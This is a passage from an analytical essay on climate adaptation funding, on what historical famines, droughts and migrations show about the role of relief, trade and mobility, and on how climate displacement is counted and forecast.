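Much of this protection costs more than poor countries can afford. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) reports a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimate that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035 to adapt. In 2024, they received about a tenth of that from the governments of developed countries, between $28.2 billion and $31.7 billion according to allAfrica (2026).

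The figures cover only international public money. Developing countries also pay for adaptation from their own budgets, and households buy fans, pumps and better seed, so the true shortfall is smaller than nine tenths. But people with little cash or credit can buy the least protection, and the governments that most need to adapt often have the least to spend.

Rich countries have agreed to triple this funding by 2035, which UNEP estimates would still cover at most 29% of what developing countries will need. They would have to increase it by more than 10% a year to triple it in 11 years. From 2023 to 2024 it grew by about $1 billion, or 3%. If it keeps growing by $1 billion a year, it will reach about $43 billion at most in 2035, or 14% of the estimated need.

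## What past droughts, famines and migrations cost

In the late 1870s, drought and hunger killed roughly one person in ten across large parts of India and northern China. The drought on the American Great Plains in the 1930s ruined farms and sent dust as far as the Atlantic coast, but it caused no famine. Both droughts developed within a few years, far faster than the global climate is warming, so speed alone can't explain the difference in deaths. Past disasters are useful evidence of what else matters, because some of the people caught in them had savings, relief and somewhere to go, and others had none.

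### How to compare disasters

A single disaster is weak evidence, because drought, war, poverty and bad government often occur together. We can learn more by comparing cases that differ in how fast conditions changed, how freely people could move and how much relief they received. For each case, we need to know whether people could foresee the change, how many died, how many left, who could not leave and how the people who moved fared.

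The choice of cases can also bias the answer. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2024) lists famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people, along with a few smaller ones. It leaves out droughts that killed few people, so relying on it alone would overstate how often severe drought brings famine. *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019) avoids this problem by starting with droughts, which it reconstructs from soil moisture. Five of India's six major famines in that period coincided with drought, but five major droughts brought no famine, and three of them came after independence in 1947.

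### India, China and Brazil, 1876–79

*Climate and the Global Famine of 1876–78* (Singh, Seager and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs these droughts from rain gauges and tree rings. In India, the winter rains failed in late 1875 and the next three rainy seasons were also very dry. The last of these, the 1877 summer monsoon, was the weakest on record. East Asia was dry from spring 1876 to summer 1878. Across the monsoon region of Asia, 1877 was the worst drought year in 800 years. At Fortaleza, in north-east Brazil, the rains failed three years in a row from 1877.

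The drought had a natural cause. After seven cool years, the tropical Pacific entered a record El Niño, and unusually warm Indian and Atlantic Oceans spread and prolonged the drought. Singh and colleagues warn that the same combination could recur, and that global warming would worsen its effects on water.

In southern India, about a year passed between the first failed rains and the start of the famine, so governments had time to prepare even though nobody in 1876 could forecast an El Niño. *The Demography of Indian Famines* (Maharatna 1992) describes how farm labourers, with nothing to plant or harvest, lost their wages just as food prices rose sharply. Many wandered in search of work. Disruption and hunger then helped epidemics spread among weakened people, and the return of heavy rain in late 1877 and 1878 made the epidemics worse.

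The colonial government had shown two years earlier that it could do more. When drought threatened Bihar in 1873–74, Sir Richard Temple imported rice from Burma and spent freely on relief. Most accounts say this prevented mass death, although the World Peace Foundation lists more than 100,000 deaths there. Critics attacked Temple for extravagance. In 1877, as famine commissioner, he cut the wage on relief works to about 450 grams of grain and a small coin for a day of hard labour. Officials sometimes placed relief works far from people's homes to test whether they were desperate enough to travel. The Bombay government spent less than a fifth of what the Bihar operation had cost, although the later famine covered a larger area and lasted longer.

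Traders also kept exporting grain, including about 320,000 tons of wheat to England. At the ration on Temple's relief works, that wheat would have fed about 1.9 million people for a year. The famine affected 58.5 million people, so keeping the wheat in India would have saved many lives but could not have ended the famine.

Estimates of the death toll differ mainly because officials recorded deaths badly. Maharatna reports official totals of 5.6 to 6.1 million, which cover only areas where the government had declared a famine. His own estimate of 8.2 million covers all of India, and he multiplied the recorded deaths by 1.74 to allow for those that village watchmen missed.

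*North China famine, 1876-79* estimates that 9.5 to 13 million of the 108 million people in the affected provinces died, and calls the drought "the catalyst but not the underlying cause". Shanxi, the worst-hit province, lies inland behind mountains, and carts and pack animals could not bring in enough grain. Population counts for the northern provinces fell by about 23 million, which would mean that 10 million or more people left, at least for a time, but the counts are too rough to give a reliable figure for migration.

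In north-east Brazil, about half a million people died. Moving was dangerous because refugees from the dry interior crowded into Fortaleza, where smallpox killed tens of thousands in 1878. Others sailed to the Amazon to tap rubber. In southern India, many labourers and weavers emigrated after the famine to work on plantations in other British colonies, under contracts that bound them for years.

The estimates for the three countries add up to roughly 15 to 22 million deaths. Singh and colleagues put the worldwide toll much higher, at more than 50 million, including 12.2 to 29.3 million in India. Historians quoted in *Timeline of major famines in India during British rule* give almost the same Indian range for all of 1876 to 1902. The higher worldwide figure therefore probably includes later famines and is not a reliable death toll for this one drought.

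### Ireland, 1845–51

The Irish famine began when potato blight, a plant disease that had come to Europe from the Americas, reached Ireland in late summer 1845. Mild, wet weather helped it spread, but the same weather a few years earlier would have done little harm because the blight had not yet arrived. The disease destroyed about a third of the Irish potato crop in 1845 and most of it in 1846.

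About 3 million of Ireland's 8.5 million people ate little except potatoes, because no other crop could feed a family from the small plots they had. The first potato crop failure surprised everyone. By 1846 people knew the disease was in the country, but the poorest had no land, seed or money to grow anything else. About a million people died, and estimates that also count births the famine prevented reach 1.5 million.

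In 1845 Belgium lost an even larger share of its potatoes than Ireland did to the same disease, yet its excess deaths were in the tens of thousands. That was about 1% of the population, less than a tenth of the share that died in Ireland. Fewer Belgians lived on potatoes alone, and more earned wages with which they could buy other food.

Relief worked when it gave people food directly. In early 1847, about 700,000 people in Ireland were employed on public works for wages that often could not buy enough food. That summer the government opened soup kitchens, which fed about 3 million people a day at their peak. People kept dying for several more years after the government closed the kitchens that autumn, moved the cost of relief onto Irish local taxes and refused help to families who held more than a quarter of an acre of land.

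At least a million people emigrated from Ireland between 1845 and 1851. They needed no visa for Britain, the United States or Canada, which is more freedom than most people in poor countries have today. Open borders saved many lives, but many of the poorest could not pay for a passage across the Atlantic, so they stayed and died. Of the about 100,000 people who sailed for Canada in 1847, at least one in six also died, at sea or soon after landing, mostly of typhus.

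### The American Dust Bowl, 1930s

In the 1910s and 1920s, farmers on the southern Great Plains ploughed up large areas of grassland to grow wheat. When drought came in the early 1930s, the wind blew the bare soil away. People on the Plains knew about drought, which had driven out many settlers in the 1890s, but few expected to lose the soil.

Hornbeck (2012), in *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl*, compared counties that lost a lot of soil with counties that lost little, to separate the effect of erosion from that of the Great Depression, which hurt both groups. Between 1930 and 1940, farmland lost about 30% of its value in the most eroded counties and 17% in moderately eroded ones, relative to counties with little erosion. Some farmers switched from wheat to hay or cattle, which suited the damaged land better, but at least until the 1950s such changes made up for less than a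 quarter of the initial loss.

This is poor support for the claim that farmers adjust quickly. These farmers lived in a rich country with banks, roads and agricultural advisers, but most of the loss remained 20 years later. Part of the loss was an equilibrium cost, because no choice of crop could bring back the topsoil. Hornbeck finds that the region adjusted mainly through population decline.

The Dust Bowl's population fell in the 1930s mainly because few newcomers replaced the people who left. The familiar picture of ruined farmers driving to California is mostly wrong. Long and Siu, in *Refugees from Dust and Shrinking Land*, traced individuals from one census to the next and found that people left the region at only slightly higher rates than in the 1920s, and that farmers were less likely to move than people in any other occupation. Chicago Booth's *Busting Myths about the Dust Bowl*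 reports that the inflow from other parts of the country dropped from 48% in the 1920s to 16% in the 1930s. Only about 10% of those who moved went to California, while 52% settled in another Dust Bowl county.

Long and Siu find that moving did no lasting damage to people's work or pay, and that farmers who moved were better off for it. Hornbeck's *Dust Bowl Migrants* finds that migrants from the eroded counties had less schooling than other migrants and earned less than the locals where they settled. These findings can both be right, because migrants with little schooling may earn less than their new neighbours and still earn more than they would have on the old farm. The two studies do disagree about who left, since Long and Siu find almost no difference between the people who moved and those who stayed.

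Dust caused some fatal lung disease, though nobody has a reliable count of the deaths. The federal government bought starving cattle, handed out food and paid people to work. The drought still harmed people who survived it. Arthi (2014), in *The dust was long in settling*, found that people exposed to the Dust Bowl as children, and especially before birth, were more likely to be poor and disabled as adults and less likely to finish college.

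### The Sahel, 1968–74

The CIA's *Sub-Saharan Africa* reports that rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt along the southern edge of the Sahara, was below average in 1968 and fell further in the following years. Governments and aid agencies therefore had several years' warning before the worst hunger, in 1972 and 1973, but large-scale food aid arrived only near the end. The drought also had precedents. Butzer's *Paleo-Environmental Perspectives on the Sahel Drought of 1968-73* (1983) found from old dunes, lakes and rivers that the region's climate had always changed quickly and by large amounts.

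The World Peace Foundation estimates that 101,000 people died in Mauritania, Mali and Niger in 1969–74, a little under 1% of their combined population. The Environment & Society Portal's *Sahel Drought and Famine, 1968–1985* gives almost the same number for a longer period and a wider area, which suggests that both are repeating a rough early estimate. Few deaths in the region were registered. Garcia and Escudero (1982), in *Constant Catastrophe*, argue that the famine only aggravated existing malnutrition. If so, there may have been fewer excess deaths than estimated, because many of the same children would have died in an ordinary year. It would also mean that normal conditions in the region were worse than a list of famines implies.

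Herders had always moved with the rain, and in these years many took their animals south, often across lightly guarded borders. Families whose animals had died could no longer live by herding, and many of them settled around towns such as Nouakchott, the capital of Mauritania, and depended on food aid. Nobody counted how many people moved or how many later returned.

An earlier drought suggests how much the aid helped. In 1913–14, drought in the West African Sahel killed about 800,000 people, according to the World Peace Foundation, which blames the colonial state's inability to provide relief. That is eight times the later toll, in a smaller population. The earlier drought may have been more severe in places, but weather alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

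### Norse Greenland, about 985–1450

Each of the disasters above struck within a few years. The end of the Norse settlements in Greenland is a closer match for slow climate change, because conditions worsened over generations. Norse farmers arrived from Iceland around 985, kept cattle and sheep, and sold walrus ivory to Europe. They probably never numbered more than a few thousand, and they were gone by about 1450.

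Lake sediments from beside a former Norse farm show a long drying trend while people lived there. Drying would have reduced the grass that farmers needed to feed their animals through the winter. The sediments show no large change in temperature over that time, although cooling was long the usual explanation.

The sea was also rising. Borreggine, Latychev and colleagues (2023), in *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment*, calculate that it rose by up to 3.3 metres along parts of the coast during the settlement, because the growing ice sheet pressed the land down and its gravity pulled the ocean towards it. The rise permanently flooded good coastal pasture, though it was too slow for anyone to notice from one year to the next. Over 465 years, 3.3 metres is about 7 millimetres a year, within the 5 to 8 millimetres a year that the IPCC projects for the world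 this century under SSP2-4.5.

Climate only partly explains the end of the Viking settlement in Greenland. The Harvard Gazette's *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (2023) calls the rising sea a likely "tipping point" at a time of social, political and economic turmoil. Plague had struck Norway, fewer trading ships came, and the market for walrus ivory had weakened. No one can say whether the settlement would have survived either the drought and flooding or the loss of trade alone.

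The harm to the settlers is equally uncertain. Archaeologists have found little sign of mass death, so many of the last settlers may have sailed to Iceland or Norway. If they did, slow change ended a society without killing most of its members. But the population was no larger than a small town's, and related communities a few days' sail away could take them in.

### An Icelandic eruption as an experiment on moving

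It is hard to measure the effects of migration by comparing people who move with people who stay, because the two groups differ to begin with. Ambitious people may be more likely to leave, and they might have earned more wherever they lived. A fair test needs something like a lottery to decide who moves.

In January 1973, a volcano erupted without warning beside the only town in Iceland's Westman Islands. The damage was confined to the town, whereas the eruptions of Laki in 1783 and Tambora in 1815 chilled distant countries and set off migrations there. The fishing fleet was in harbour and took almost all of the roughly 5,200 residents to the mainland within hours. One man died. Over the next months, lava covered about a third of the houses. Most families whose houses survived went back, while those who had lost theirs were much more likely to settle elsewhere.

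Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson (2022), in *The Gift of Moving*, compared the two groups decades later. Their method is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose 40% of children from destroyed houses moved away for good, compared with 25% of children from houses that survived. The lava then changed where 15 in every 100 children grew up. If the first group later earned 12% more on average, and moving was the only reason, the whole gain belongs to those 15:

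gain from moving = 12% ÷ 0.15 = 80%

Moving raised the yearly earnings of people who were children at the time by an estimated 83% or so, and gave them about 3.5 more years of schooling. The earnings estimate is imprecise because the division that turns a 12% gap into an 80% gain magnifies any error in the gap by the same factor. Their parents gained nothing, and in an earlier version of the paper, Nakamura and colleagues found that people over 25 were slightly worse off for having moved.

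The gains to children are surprising because the town was richer than most of Iceland. Nakamura and colleagues think the children gained because they could find jobs that suited them better. Fishing on the islands paid well, but there was little other work, so a child who would have made a good lawyer or engineer gained a great deal by growing up elsewhere. Adults already had skills and friends that were worth more at home.

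This is evidence that staying put has hidden disadvantages and that a forced move can help the young. But it is close to a best case for climate migration. The families moved a short distance within their own country, where they spoke the language, could take any job and could send their children to free schools, and the state compensated them for their houses. They made up only about 2.5% of Iceland's population, so they hardly affected wages or rents on the mainland. A family in Niger that has lost its animals has almost none of these advantages, and its children may leave school instead of staying on for 3.5 more years. Both groups studied in Iceland also went through the eruption, so the comparison measures the effect of moving permanently and leaves out the harm that the disaster did to everyone.

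### Did policy matter more than weather?

Many historians blame the great famines on governments rather than droughts. Singh and colleagues, including the historian Mike Davis, accept that drought triggered the famines of the 1870s but argue that political and economic factors turned crop failure into mass death. They especially blame the neglect or destruction of traditional water and grain stores.

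Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?*, argues that a theory of why famines happened must also explain why they stopped. After about 1900, droughts in India killed far fewer people. The rains had not become more reliable, and British rule lasted until 1947, so neither weather nor colonialism alone can explain the change. Roy thinks that the state in the 1870s had too little money and knowledge to respond much better, and that it slowly learned.

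The test weakens the case against the government less than it seems to, because policy can change while the rulers stay the same. The disaster of 1876–78 led the British to write the Famine Codes, which were instructions for recognising a famine early and relieving it. By Maharatna's figures, deaths in major famines fell from about 8 million in 1876–78 to between 2 and 3 million in 1907–08, and he suggests that better relief was one reason. The government also had some knowledge of what to do in 1876, since the same official had organised the rice imports for Bihar. Roy's argument about money is stronger, because feeding southern India would have cost far more than feeding Bihar.

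Burgess and Donaldson (2012), in *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?*, compared Indian districts before and after a railway reached them, using the period from 1861 to 1930. A year of poor rain raised death rates sharply before the railway arrived but had almost no effect on them afterwards.

A hypothetical district normally harvests 100 tonnes of grain, which sells for 1 rupee a kilogram. Drought cuts the harvest to 60 tonnes.

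| | Price of grain, rupees per kilogram | Income from the harvest, rupees | Grain a labourer can buy with 10 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 1.00 | 100,000 | 10 kg |
| Drought, no railway | 1.67 | 100,000 | 6 kg |
| Drought, with railway | 1.00 | 60,000 | 10 kg |

Without a railway, the high price of grain protects farmers who still have some to sell, while labourers go hungry. A railway lets traders bring in grain from elsewhere, so the price hardly moves. Farmers lose more money than they would without the railway, but Burgess and Donaldson find that people's real incomes, or what their earnings could buy, became steadier overall.

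Railways do not help a labourer who has lost all wages, and they can carry grain out of a hungry district if people elsewhere will pay more. Trade therefore works best together with relief, which gives hungry people money to buy food, so that traders bring it to them. Other things also improved in the decades when the railways were built, so timing alone could mislead. However, Burgess and Donaldson compare districts with and without railways in the same years, and the British chose many of the routes for military reasons, so the lines are unlikely to have simply gone to places that were already becoming safer.

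A lack of water may have mattered more than a lack of food. *Famines in India* (Roy, 2021) argues that the famines of India's dry regions were mainly failures of water supply, and that they ended partly because people gained better access to water between about 1880 and 1930. Hickel, in *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, objects that more than 1.2 million people also died in the north in 1877, which Roy's account of the dry south does not cover. This limits how much water can explain, but water may still have been important.

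The best evidence comes from droughts that struck the same place under different conditions. In 1920–21, drought hit several of the northern Chinese provinces that had suffered drought in the 1870s. Chinese charities, local governments and foreign donors organised relief, warlords let grain and refugees pass, and about 500,000 people died. When drought returned in 1928–30, amid civil war and with far weaker relief, about 10 million died, according to the World Peace Foundation. In southern India, the 2016–18 drought was worse than the one behind the famine of the 1870s, according to researchers cited in Mongabay-India's *Most famines in south India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021). It caused a water crisis in Chennai, but no famine.

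These comparisons partly support the claim that policy mattered more than weather. Weather largely determined when and where the droughts became dangerous, but relief, trade and wealth determined whether thousands or millions died. The effects of weather and policy multiply, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense. A severe drought does limited damage where people can buy food, and a government's carelessness may do little harm until the rains fail. Policy can also cause a famine even when weather contributes little, as it did in China in 1958–62, when about 36 million people died.

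### What separated high from low death tolls

The next table compares warning time with deaths. Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of trouble and the peak in deaths.

| Case | Warning | Share of the affected population who died | Main protection, or lack of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1876–78 | 1 to 2 years | About 10% | Little relief, lost wages, high food prices |
| North China, 1876–79 | 1 to 2 years | 9 to 12% | Weak state, poor transport |
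| Ireland, 1845–51 | About 1 year | About 12% | One staple food, relief withdrawn early |
| Sahel, 1969–74 | About 4 years | About 1% | Late but substantial food aid |
| Dust Bowl, 1930s | Several years | Very small | Savings, federal relief, free movement |
| Westman Islands, 1973 | None | One person | Boats, compensation, free movement |

The people with the least warning suffered the fewest deaths, because they had boats in the harbour and a rich country to receive them. People in Ireland and India had a year or more of warning, but most of those who died had no means to act on it.

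That weakens the argument that time is the main protection when change is slow. A century of gradual warming gives governments time to build reservoirs, stores and railways, and families time to save. But if they don't, people will be as exposed to the next severe drought as before, and a drought takes only a year or two to develop however slowly the average climate changes.

Freedom to move helped most where people also had money and somewhere to work. During the famine, the Irish were free to leave for three continents, but about as many died as left. In the Dust Bowl, people could move to the next county, find a job and claim relief. Refugees who reached Fortaleza in 1878 found a crowded camp and smallpox. Migration saved lives when people left early and in reasonable health, but it was often deadly for those who left late and starving.

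### How these cases can mislead

Historical evidence on migrants is biased towards those who survived. Long and Siu could trace only people who appeared in both censuses, so their results leave out anyone who died in between. The success of Irish families in America is well known, but the people who died of typhus on the way in 1847 left no descendants to write about them. This bias is smallest for the Westman Islands, where nearly everyone survived, and largest for the famines, so fleeing a famine was probably worse on average than the survivors' later lives suggest.

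Counting every migrant as a climate migrant overstates how many people the climate displaced. Close to a million people had left Ireland for North America in the 30 years before the blight, and many people left the Plains in the 1920s, before the drought. As with excess deaths, a disaster accounts only for departures above the normal number. If 30 in every 100 people left a county in the 1930s and 28 would have left anyway, the drought drove out two. It may also have kept away newcomers, who don't appear in a count of migrants. Researchers can estimate normal movement from modern statistics on weather and migration, which cover many more places and years than a single historical case.

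Death rates from the 1870s are a poor guide to death rates in richer societies. About 250 million people live in the southern Indian states, so if the 10% death rate of the 1870s had recurred in 2016–18, 25 million would have died. Our World in Data estimates that famines killed 128 million people between the 1860s and 2016, but finds that recent famines have typically been far less deadly and have struck a much smaller part of the world.

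Drought can still lead to famine where war stops food and aid from getting through. In 2011–12, drought struck southern and central Somalia during a civil war, and an armed group barred many aid agencies from the areas it held. About 258,000 people died, nearly 5% of the population and about 10% of children under five.

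## Counting present displacement and forecasting future migration

Storms, floods, droughts and other weather hazards forced people from their homes 27.2 million times in 2025, according to the *Global Report on Internal Displacement* (2026) by the Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), which publishes the standard world figures. Forecasts of how many people will move because of climate change by 2050 range from 44 million to more than a billion. None of these numbers measures suffering directly. They include people who spent two safe nights in a shelter and omit people who needed to leave but could not.

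### Movements and people

IDMC publishes two figures. The first is the number of movements, or forced departures from home within a country, during the year, so a woman who flees three typhoons that year adds three. The second is the number of people still displaced on 31 December, including those who left home in earlier years.

| Cause | Movements in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Storms | 17.9 million |
| Floods | 7.9 million |
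| Wildfires | 694,000 |
| Drought | 529,000 |
| Other weather, such as landslides and extreme temperatures | 144,000 |
| Earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes | 2.5 million |
| Mixed disasters | 297,000 |
| All disasters | 29.9 million |

At the end of the year, 13.6 million people were still displaced by disasters, fewer than half the number of disaster movements that year. War and other violence caused 32.3 million movements, but more than twice as many people, 68.6 million, were still displaced by them at the end of the year. Many people who flee a war remain displaced for longer than those who flee a storm, most of whom go home fairly soon.

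The number of disaster movements fell by 35% from 2024 to 2025, mainly because there were fewer large floods, but the number of people still displaced by disasters rose by 37%, or about 3.7 million. Better counting probably explains most or all of that increase, because a new nationwide survey in Bangladesh found 5 million people displaced by disasters, some of them for years.

Repeated movements matter most in the Philippines, which recorded more than a third of the world's disaster movements. Typhoon Kalmaegi caused almost 3.2 million movements there in early November, and Typhoon Fung-wong caused another 3.6 million a few days later. East Asia and the Pacific recorded 17.5 million disaster movements during the year, and about 1.3 million people were still displaced at the end of it.

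### Evacuations that raise the count

Hurricane Melissa shows that a larger displacement count can go with less harm. Cuba evacuated 735,000 people up to two days before the storm arrived in October 2025. It reported no deaths, and about 2,700 people were still displaced at the end of the year. Jamaica, which evacuated relatively few people in advance, had 279,000 movements, and about as many people were still displaced at the end of the year.

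Hurricane Melissa caused more than twice as many displacement movements in Cuba as in Jamaica. If the Cubans were away for a week on average, which is only a guess, they spent about 14,000 person-years displaced. The Jamaicans had spent about 46,000 by New Year, and most of their displacement may have been still to come. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evacuation, because Melissa was a category five hurricane in Jamaica and a category three in Cuba. Evacuation also doesn't prevent damage to houses, though it saves lives.

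IDMC identified 2.4 million early evacuations in 2025, including about 1.5 million in Chile before a tsunami that did no major damage. It calls the total a significant underestimate, because national statistics rarely record whether people left before or after a hazard struck.

IDMC's *Countdown to 2030* counts 264.8 million movements of people displaced by disasters in 2015–2024, or about 26 million a year. The 2025 figure was 13% above that average. Worse weather could explain the increase, but so could better warnings, more complete records or more people living in exposed places. The figures also include movements that would have happened without warming, so they don't measure how much displacement warming has added.

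### The slow hazards are counted worst

Drought accounts for less than 2% of recorded disaster movements, and IDMC's breakdown doesn't list sea-level rise separately. More people may move because of these hazards than the records show. A family that leaves a failing farm one member at a time after three dry years looks like any other family moving for work. IDMC says national disaster agencies tend to treat gradual damage as a development problem, so it often goes unreported.

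Where monitors look for displacement from slow environmental damage, they find it. In Malda district in West Bengal, riverbank erosion caused about 80,000 movements in 2025, and none of the people displaced could return. Recorded drought displacement in Africa fell that year, partly because reporting weakened. Less displacement data was available in 15% of the countries and territories that IDMC monitors, three times the share in 2024, and cuts in humanitarian funding were one cause.

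Displacement statistics are a poor test of whether slow warming can avoid large humanitarian costs, because they are most complete for storms and floods and weakest for gradual changes.

### What bad weather does to migration

Researchers can also use ordinary migration statistics to check whether more people leave a place after unusual heat or drought. *A Meta-Analysis of Country-Level Studies on Environmental Change and Migration* (Hoffmann, Dimitrova and colleagues) combined 1,803 estimates from 30 such studies published between 2006 and 2019.

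The studies measured weather and migration in different units, so Hoffmann and colleagues converted every estimate into standard deviations, gave less weight to the imprecise ones and averaged them. A one standard deviation change in the weather was associated with a 0.021 standard deviation rise in migration. If a country's yearly emigration typically varies by 1,000 people, that is about 21 extra emigrants.

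Weather probably affects migration, though the effect is small. If it had no effect, about 2.5% of the estimates would be significantly positive by chance and 2.5% significantly negative. The actual shares were 23.1% and 5.5%. Higher temperatures had the strongest effect, while changes in total rainfall had little.

The average is less informative about moves within countries, which are probably the most common response. Only 12% of the estimates cover these moves, mostly through the share of people living in cities, which misses anyone who moves from one village to another. Hoffmann, Abel and colleagues (2024), in *Drought and aridity influence internal migration worldwide*, partly filled this gap with census data on 107,840 migration flows inside 72 countries, and found that drought and aridity do affect internal migration. The effect isn't universal, though. *Drought is associated with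 human migration* (2026) reports that drought was a major predictor of migration in only about 11% of the regions it analysed, with the most robust links in middle-income ones.

Large changes in opposite directions can also average out to a small one. Stanford University's *Study finds extreme weather changes who migrates, not just how many* describes projections for a world more than 2.1 °C warmer than before industrialisation. By 2100, older adults with little schooling would migrate about 25% more often, while migration by the youngest people with the least schooling would fall by up to a third. Overall migration would change by only 1 to 5%. The researchers held politics, conflict and job opportunities fixed, so these figures estimate the effect of weather alone, not total migration.

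In the newest worldwide study, *Compound and heterogeneous relationships between climate extremes and global net migration*, Petrova, Zantout and colleagues (2026) compared floods, droughts and tropical cyclones with net migration (arrivals minus departures) in districts across 216 countries and territories from 2000 to 2019. In districts that usually lose people, net migration fell in the year after a flood, and the effect faded over the next four years. In these districts, net migration also fell two years after a drought in richer countries, but the researchers found no clear response to a single drought in poorer ones.

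These results need some caution. A fall in net migration can mean that more people left or that fewer came. The yearly figures come from interpolated population maps, not from counts of people moving. Petrova and colleagues report 80% intervals for the delayed effects, a loose standard under which roughly one test in five would show a clear effect by chance even if there were none. Because they tested many combinations of hazard, delay and income, some of the detailed patterns are probably noise.

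### Why a bad year can keep the poorest at home

A drought gives people a reason to move but also takes away the money they would need to do so. Suppose a failed harvest costs each family $300, moving to the nearest city costs $200 for the bus and the first month's rent, and moving abroad costs $1,500.

| Savings before the drought | Savings after | City | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $100 | No longer affordable | Never affordable |
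| $1,700 | $1,400 | Affordable | No longer affordable |
| $3,000 | $2,700 | Affordable | Affordable |

The drought may persuade the richest family to go abroad and the middle one to try living in the city. The poorest family could have left before the drought but no longer can. If the drought causes one family to leave and prevents another from leaving, the migration statistics show no change.

The evidence fits this picture reasonably well. In the studies that Hoffmann and colleagues combined, samples of only low-income countries gave effects 0.074 standard deviations lower than samples with none, a difference more than three times the average effect. Dependence on farming raised the effect, so bad weather does not necessarily reduce emigration from every poor country. Petrova and colleagues found that two to four drought years in a row were associated with fewer departures from poor districts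 that usually lose people. They note this could also mean that people had adapted where they were.

*Household mobility responses to weather extremes in Kyrgyzstan* (Kimsanova, Herzfeld and colleagues, 2026) followed households from 2013 to 2022. About 16% of Kyrgyzstan's citizens live abroad, and the money they send home is worth nearly a fifth of GDP. Among the worst-off third of households, more severe dry spells in neighbouring districts were associated with a 5 to 6 percentage point lower chance of international migration. But harsh winters also kept better-off households at home, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Some people stay because of family duties or attachment to their land, and it would be wrong to call them trapped.

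Benveniste and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility*, estimated how much climate change could reduce emigration by the poor. They divided the world into 16 regions and each region's people into five income groups, then simulated migration with and without economic damage from climate change. In a medium scenario, this damage reduced the poorest group's emigration in 2100 by more than 10%. The reduction reached 35% in more pessimistic scenarios that included catastrophic damage, with 6 °C of warming halving world GDP.

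The percentages represent fewer people than they might suggest. Wu (2022), in *Climate change will make it harder for world's poorest to migrate*, reports that climate damage would reduce emigration among the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa by about 40,000 people over the last decade of the century. This group contains hundreds of millions of people, and hardly any of them could afford to emigrate even without climate damage. The 10% and 35% figures measure only how many more people warming would trap, so they exclude most of the trapped population.

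Migrants also help those who stay by sending money home, but in the medium scenario, climate damage to the poorest group exceeded these payments in 10 of the 16 regions. The model covers only international migration, so it can't show how many people would also lose the means to reach the nearest city.

### Fifty million refugees by 2010

In the best-known migration forecast, the British environmental scientist Norman Myers estimated that the world had 25 million environmental refugees in the mid-1990s and thought the number could double by 2010. He based his figures largely on estimates of how many people lived under severe environmental stress, not on counts of people who had left.

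The United Nations Environment Programme published a map of where the 50 million would come from, including several tropical islands. In 2011, after journalists pointed out that populations on some of those islands had grown, the programme removed the map from its website.

Myers's forecast was flawed because it was too loosely defined to be scored. The Center for Global Development's *We Can't Predict How Many People Will Move Because of Climate Change* lists it as a forecast of cross-border migration. On that reading it was badly wrong, because the world had only about 15 million refugees of every kind at the end of 2010. But Myers also included people who stayed in their own countries, and nobody kept a count that matched his definition. Someone could cite the 45.8 million disaster movements of 2024 to argue that he was merely early, although most of the people who moved were not refugees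 in any ordinary sense.

Later forecasts have not converged. For 2050, the Center for Global Development lists forecasts by Myers (162 million people), the charity Christian Aid (300 million) and the Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank (over 1 billion). These figures count different things, and it is unclear whether the people in the largest one cross borders.

### How Groundswell gets from 44 to 216 million

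The World Bank's *Groundswell* reports of 2018 and 2021 use a clearer method. They project that 44 to 216 million people in six developing regions will move within their own countries by 2050 because of slow changes in climate.

1. The modellers divided each country into small cells and took its future population from a standard scenario.
2. They used past censuses to estimate how changes in water supply and crop growth had affected where people lived.
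3. They projected how the population would be spread in 2050 if the climate had no further effect.
4. They repeated the projection with changes in water and crops, and with the rising sea making some coastal land unusable.
5. They counted the difference between the two projections as climate migrants.

The model compares a district's projected population with and without climate change, and doesn't simulate individual decisions to leave home. If a district would have 1 million people in 2050 without climate change and 900,000 with it, the model counts 100,000 climate migrants. Some of them may be people who would have moved to the district but didn't, as happened in the Dust Bowl.

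The low end of the range, 44 million, comes from a scenario with low emissions, and the high end, 216 million, comes from one with very high emissions and unequal development. The World Bank said prompt action could cut the number by as much as 80%, but this compares the highest result in the worst scenario with the lowest result in the best one, so the typical benefit is smaller. The high-emissions path has also become implausible, although that matters less for 2050 than for 2100.

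The model counts only internal moves because it spreads a fixed national population over the country's own cells, so nobody can leave. This simplification is defensible. In a separate set of projections for Africa, also listed by the Center for Global Development, 47 to 113 million people move within countries by 2050 and only 1.2 million cross a border. Cross-border migration also depends on visa rules, which nobody can forecast for 2050.

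A more serious weakness is that Groundswell leaves out adaptation. The Center for Global Development describes a study of China in which unusual temperatures increased permanent internal migration before 2000 and reduced it afterwards, as people became less poor and less dependent on the harvest. If that effect can reverse within about 20 years, a model fitted to past censuses could be badly wrong by 2050.

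The Groundswell and IDMC figures can't be used to check each other, because Groundswell covers lasting moves caused by slow change, while IDMC mostly records people fleeing storms and floods for a short time. Groundswell's upper figure averages roughly 7 million people a year over 30 years, far below the 27.2 million weather-related movements IDMC recorded in 2025.

### Exposure is not movement

Many of the largest numbers are forecasts of exposure, meaning how many people will live in places with a certain climate. Readers and headline writers then assume that these people will leave. An analysis on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, cites research in which up to 39% of the world's people could live outside the "human climate niche" by 2100 in a worst case. The niche is the range of climates in which most people have historically lived. At today's population, that would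 be about 3 billion people, but the figure is not an estimate of how many would move.

Not everyone exposed to a climate hazard migrates. Suppose that 100 million people are exposed to dangerous heat. Half can protect themselves, and the other 50 million suffer. Of those, 20 million want to leave, but only 10 million can afford to move and have somewhere that will let them in. The exposure forecast is then 100 million and the migration forecast is 10 million. Neither separately counts the 10 million people who want to leave but can't.

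Models that ignore these steps can give strange results. The Center for Global Development mentions one that predicted large migration to the cooler north of Nigeria, which people are now leaving to escape armed groups. Another predicted that the century's largest migration would be from India to China, which is unlikely given relations between the two governments.

### Who decides that a place is uninhabitable?

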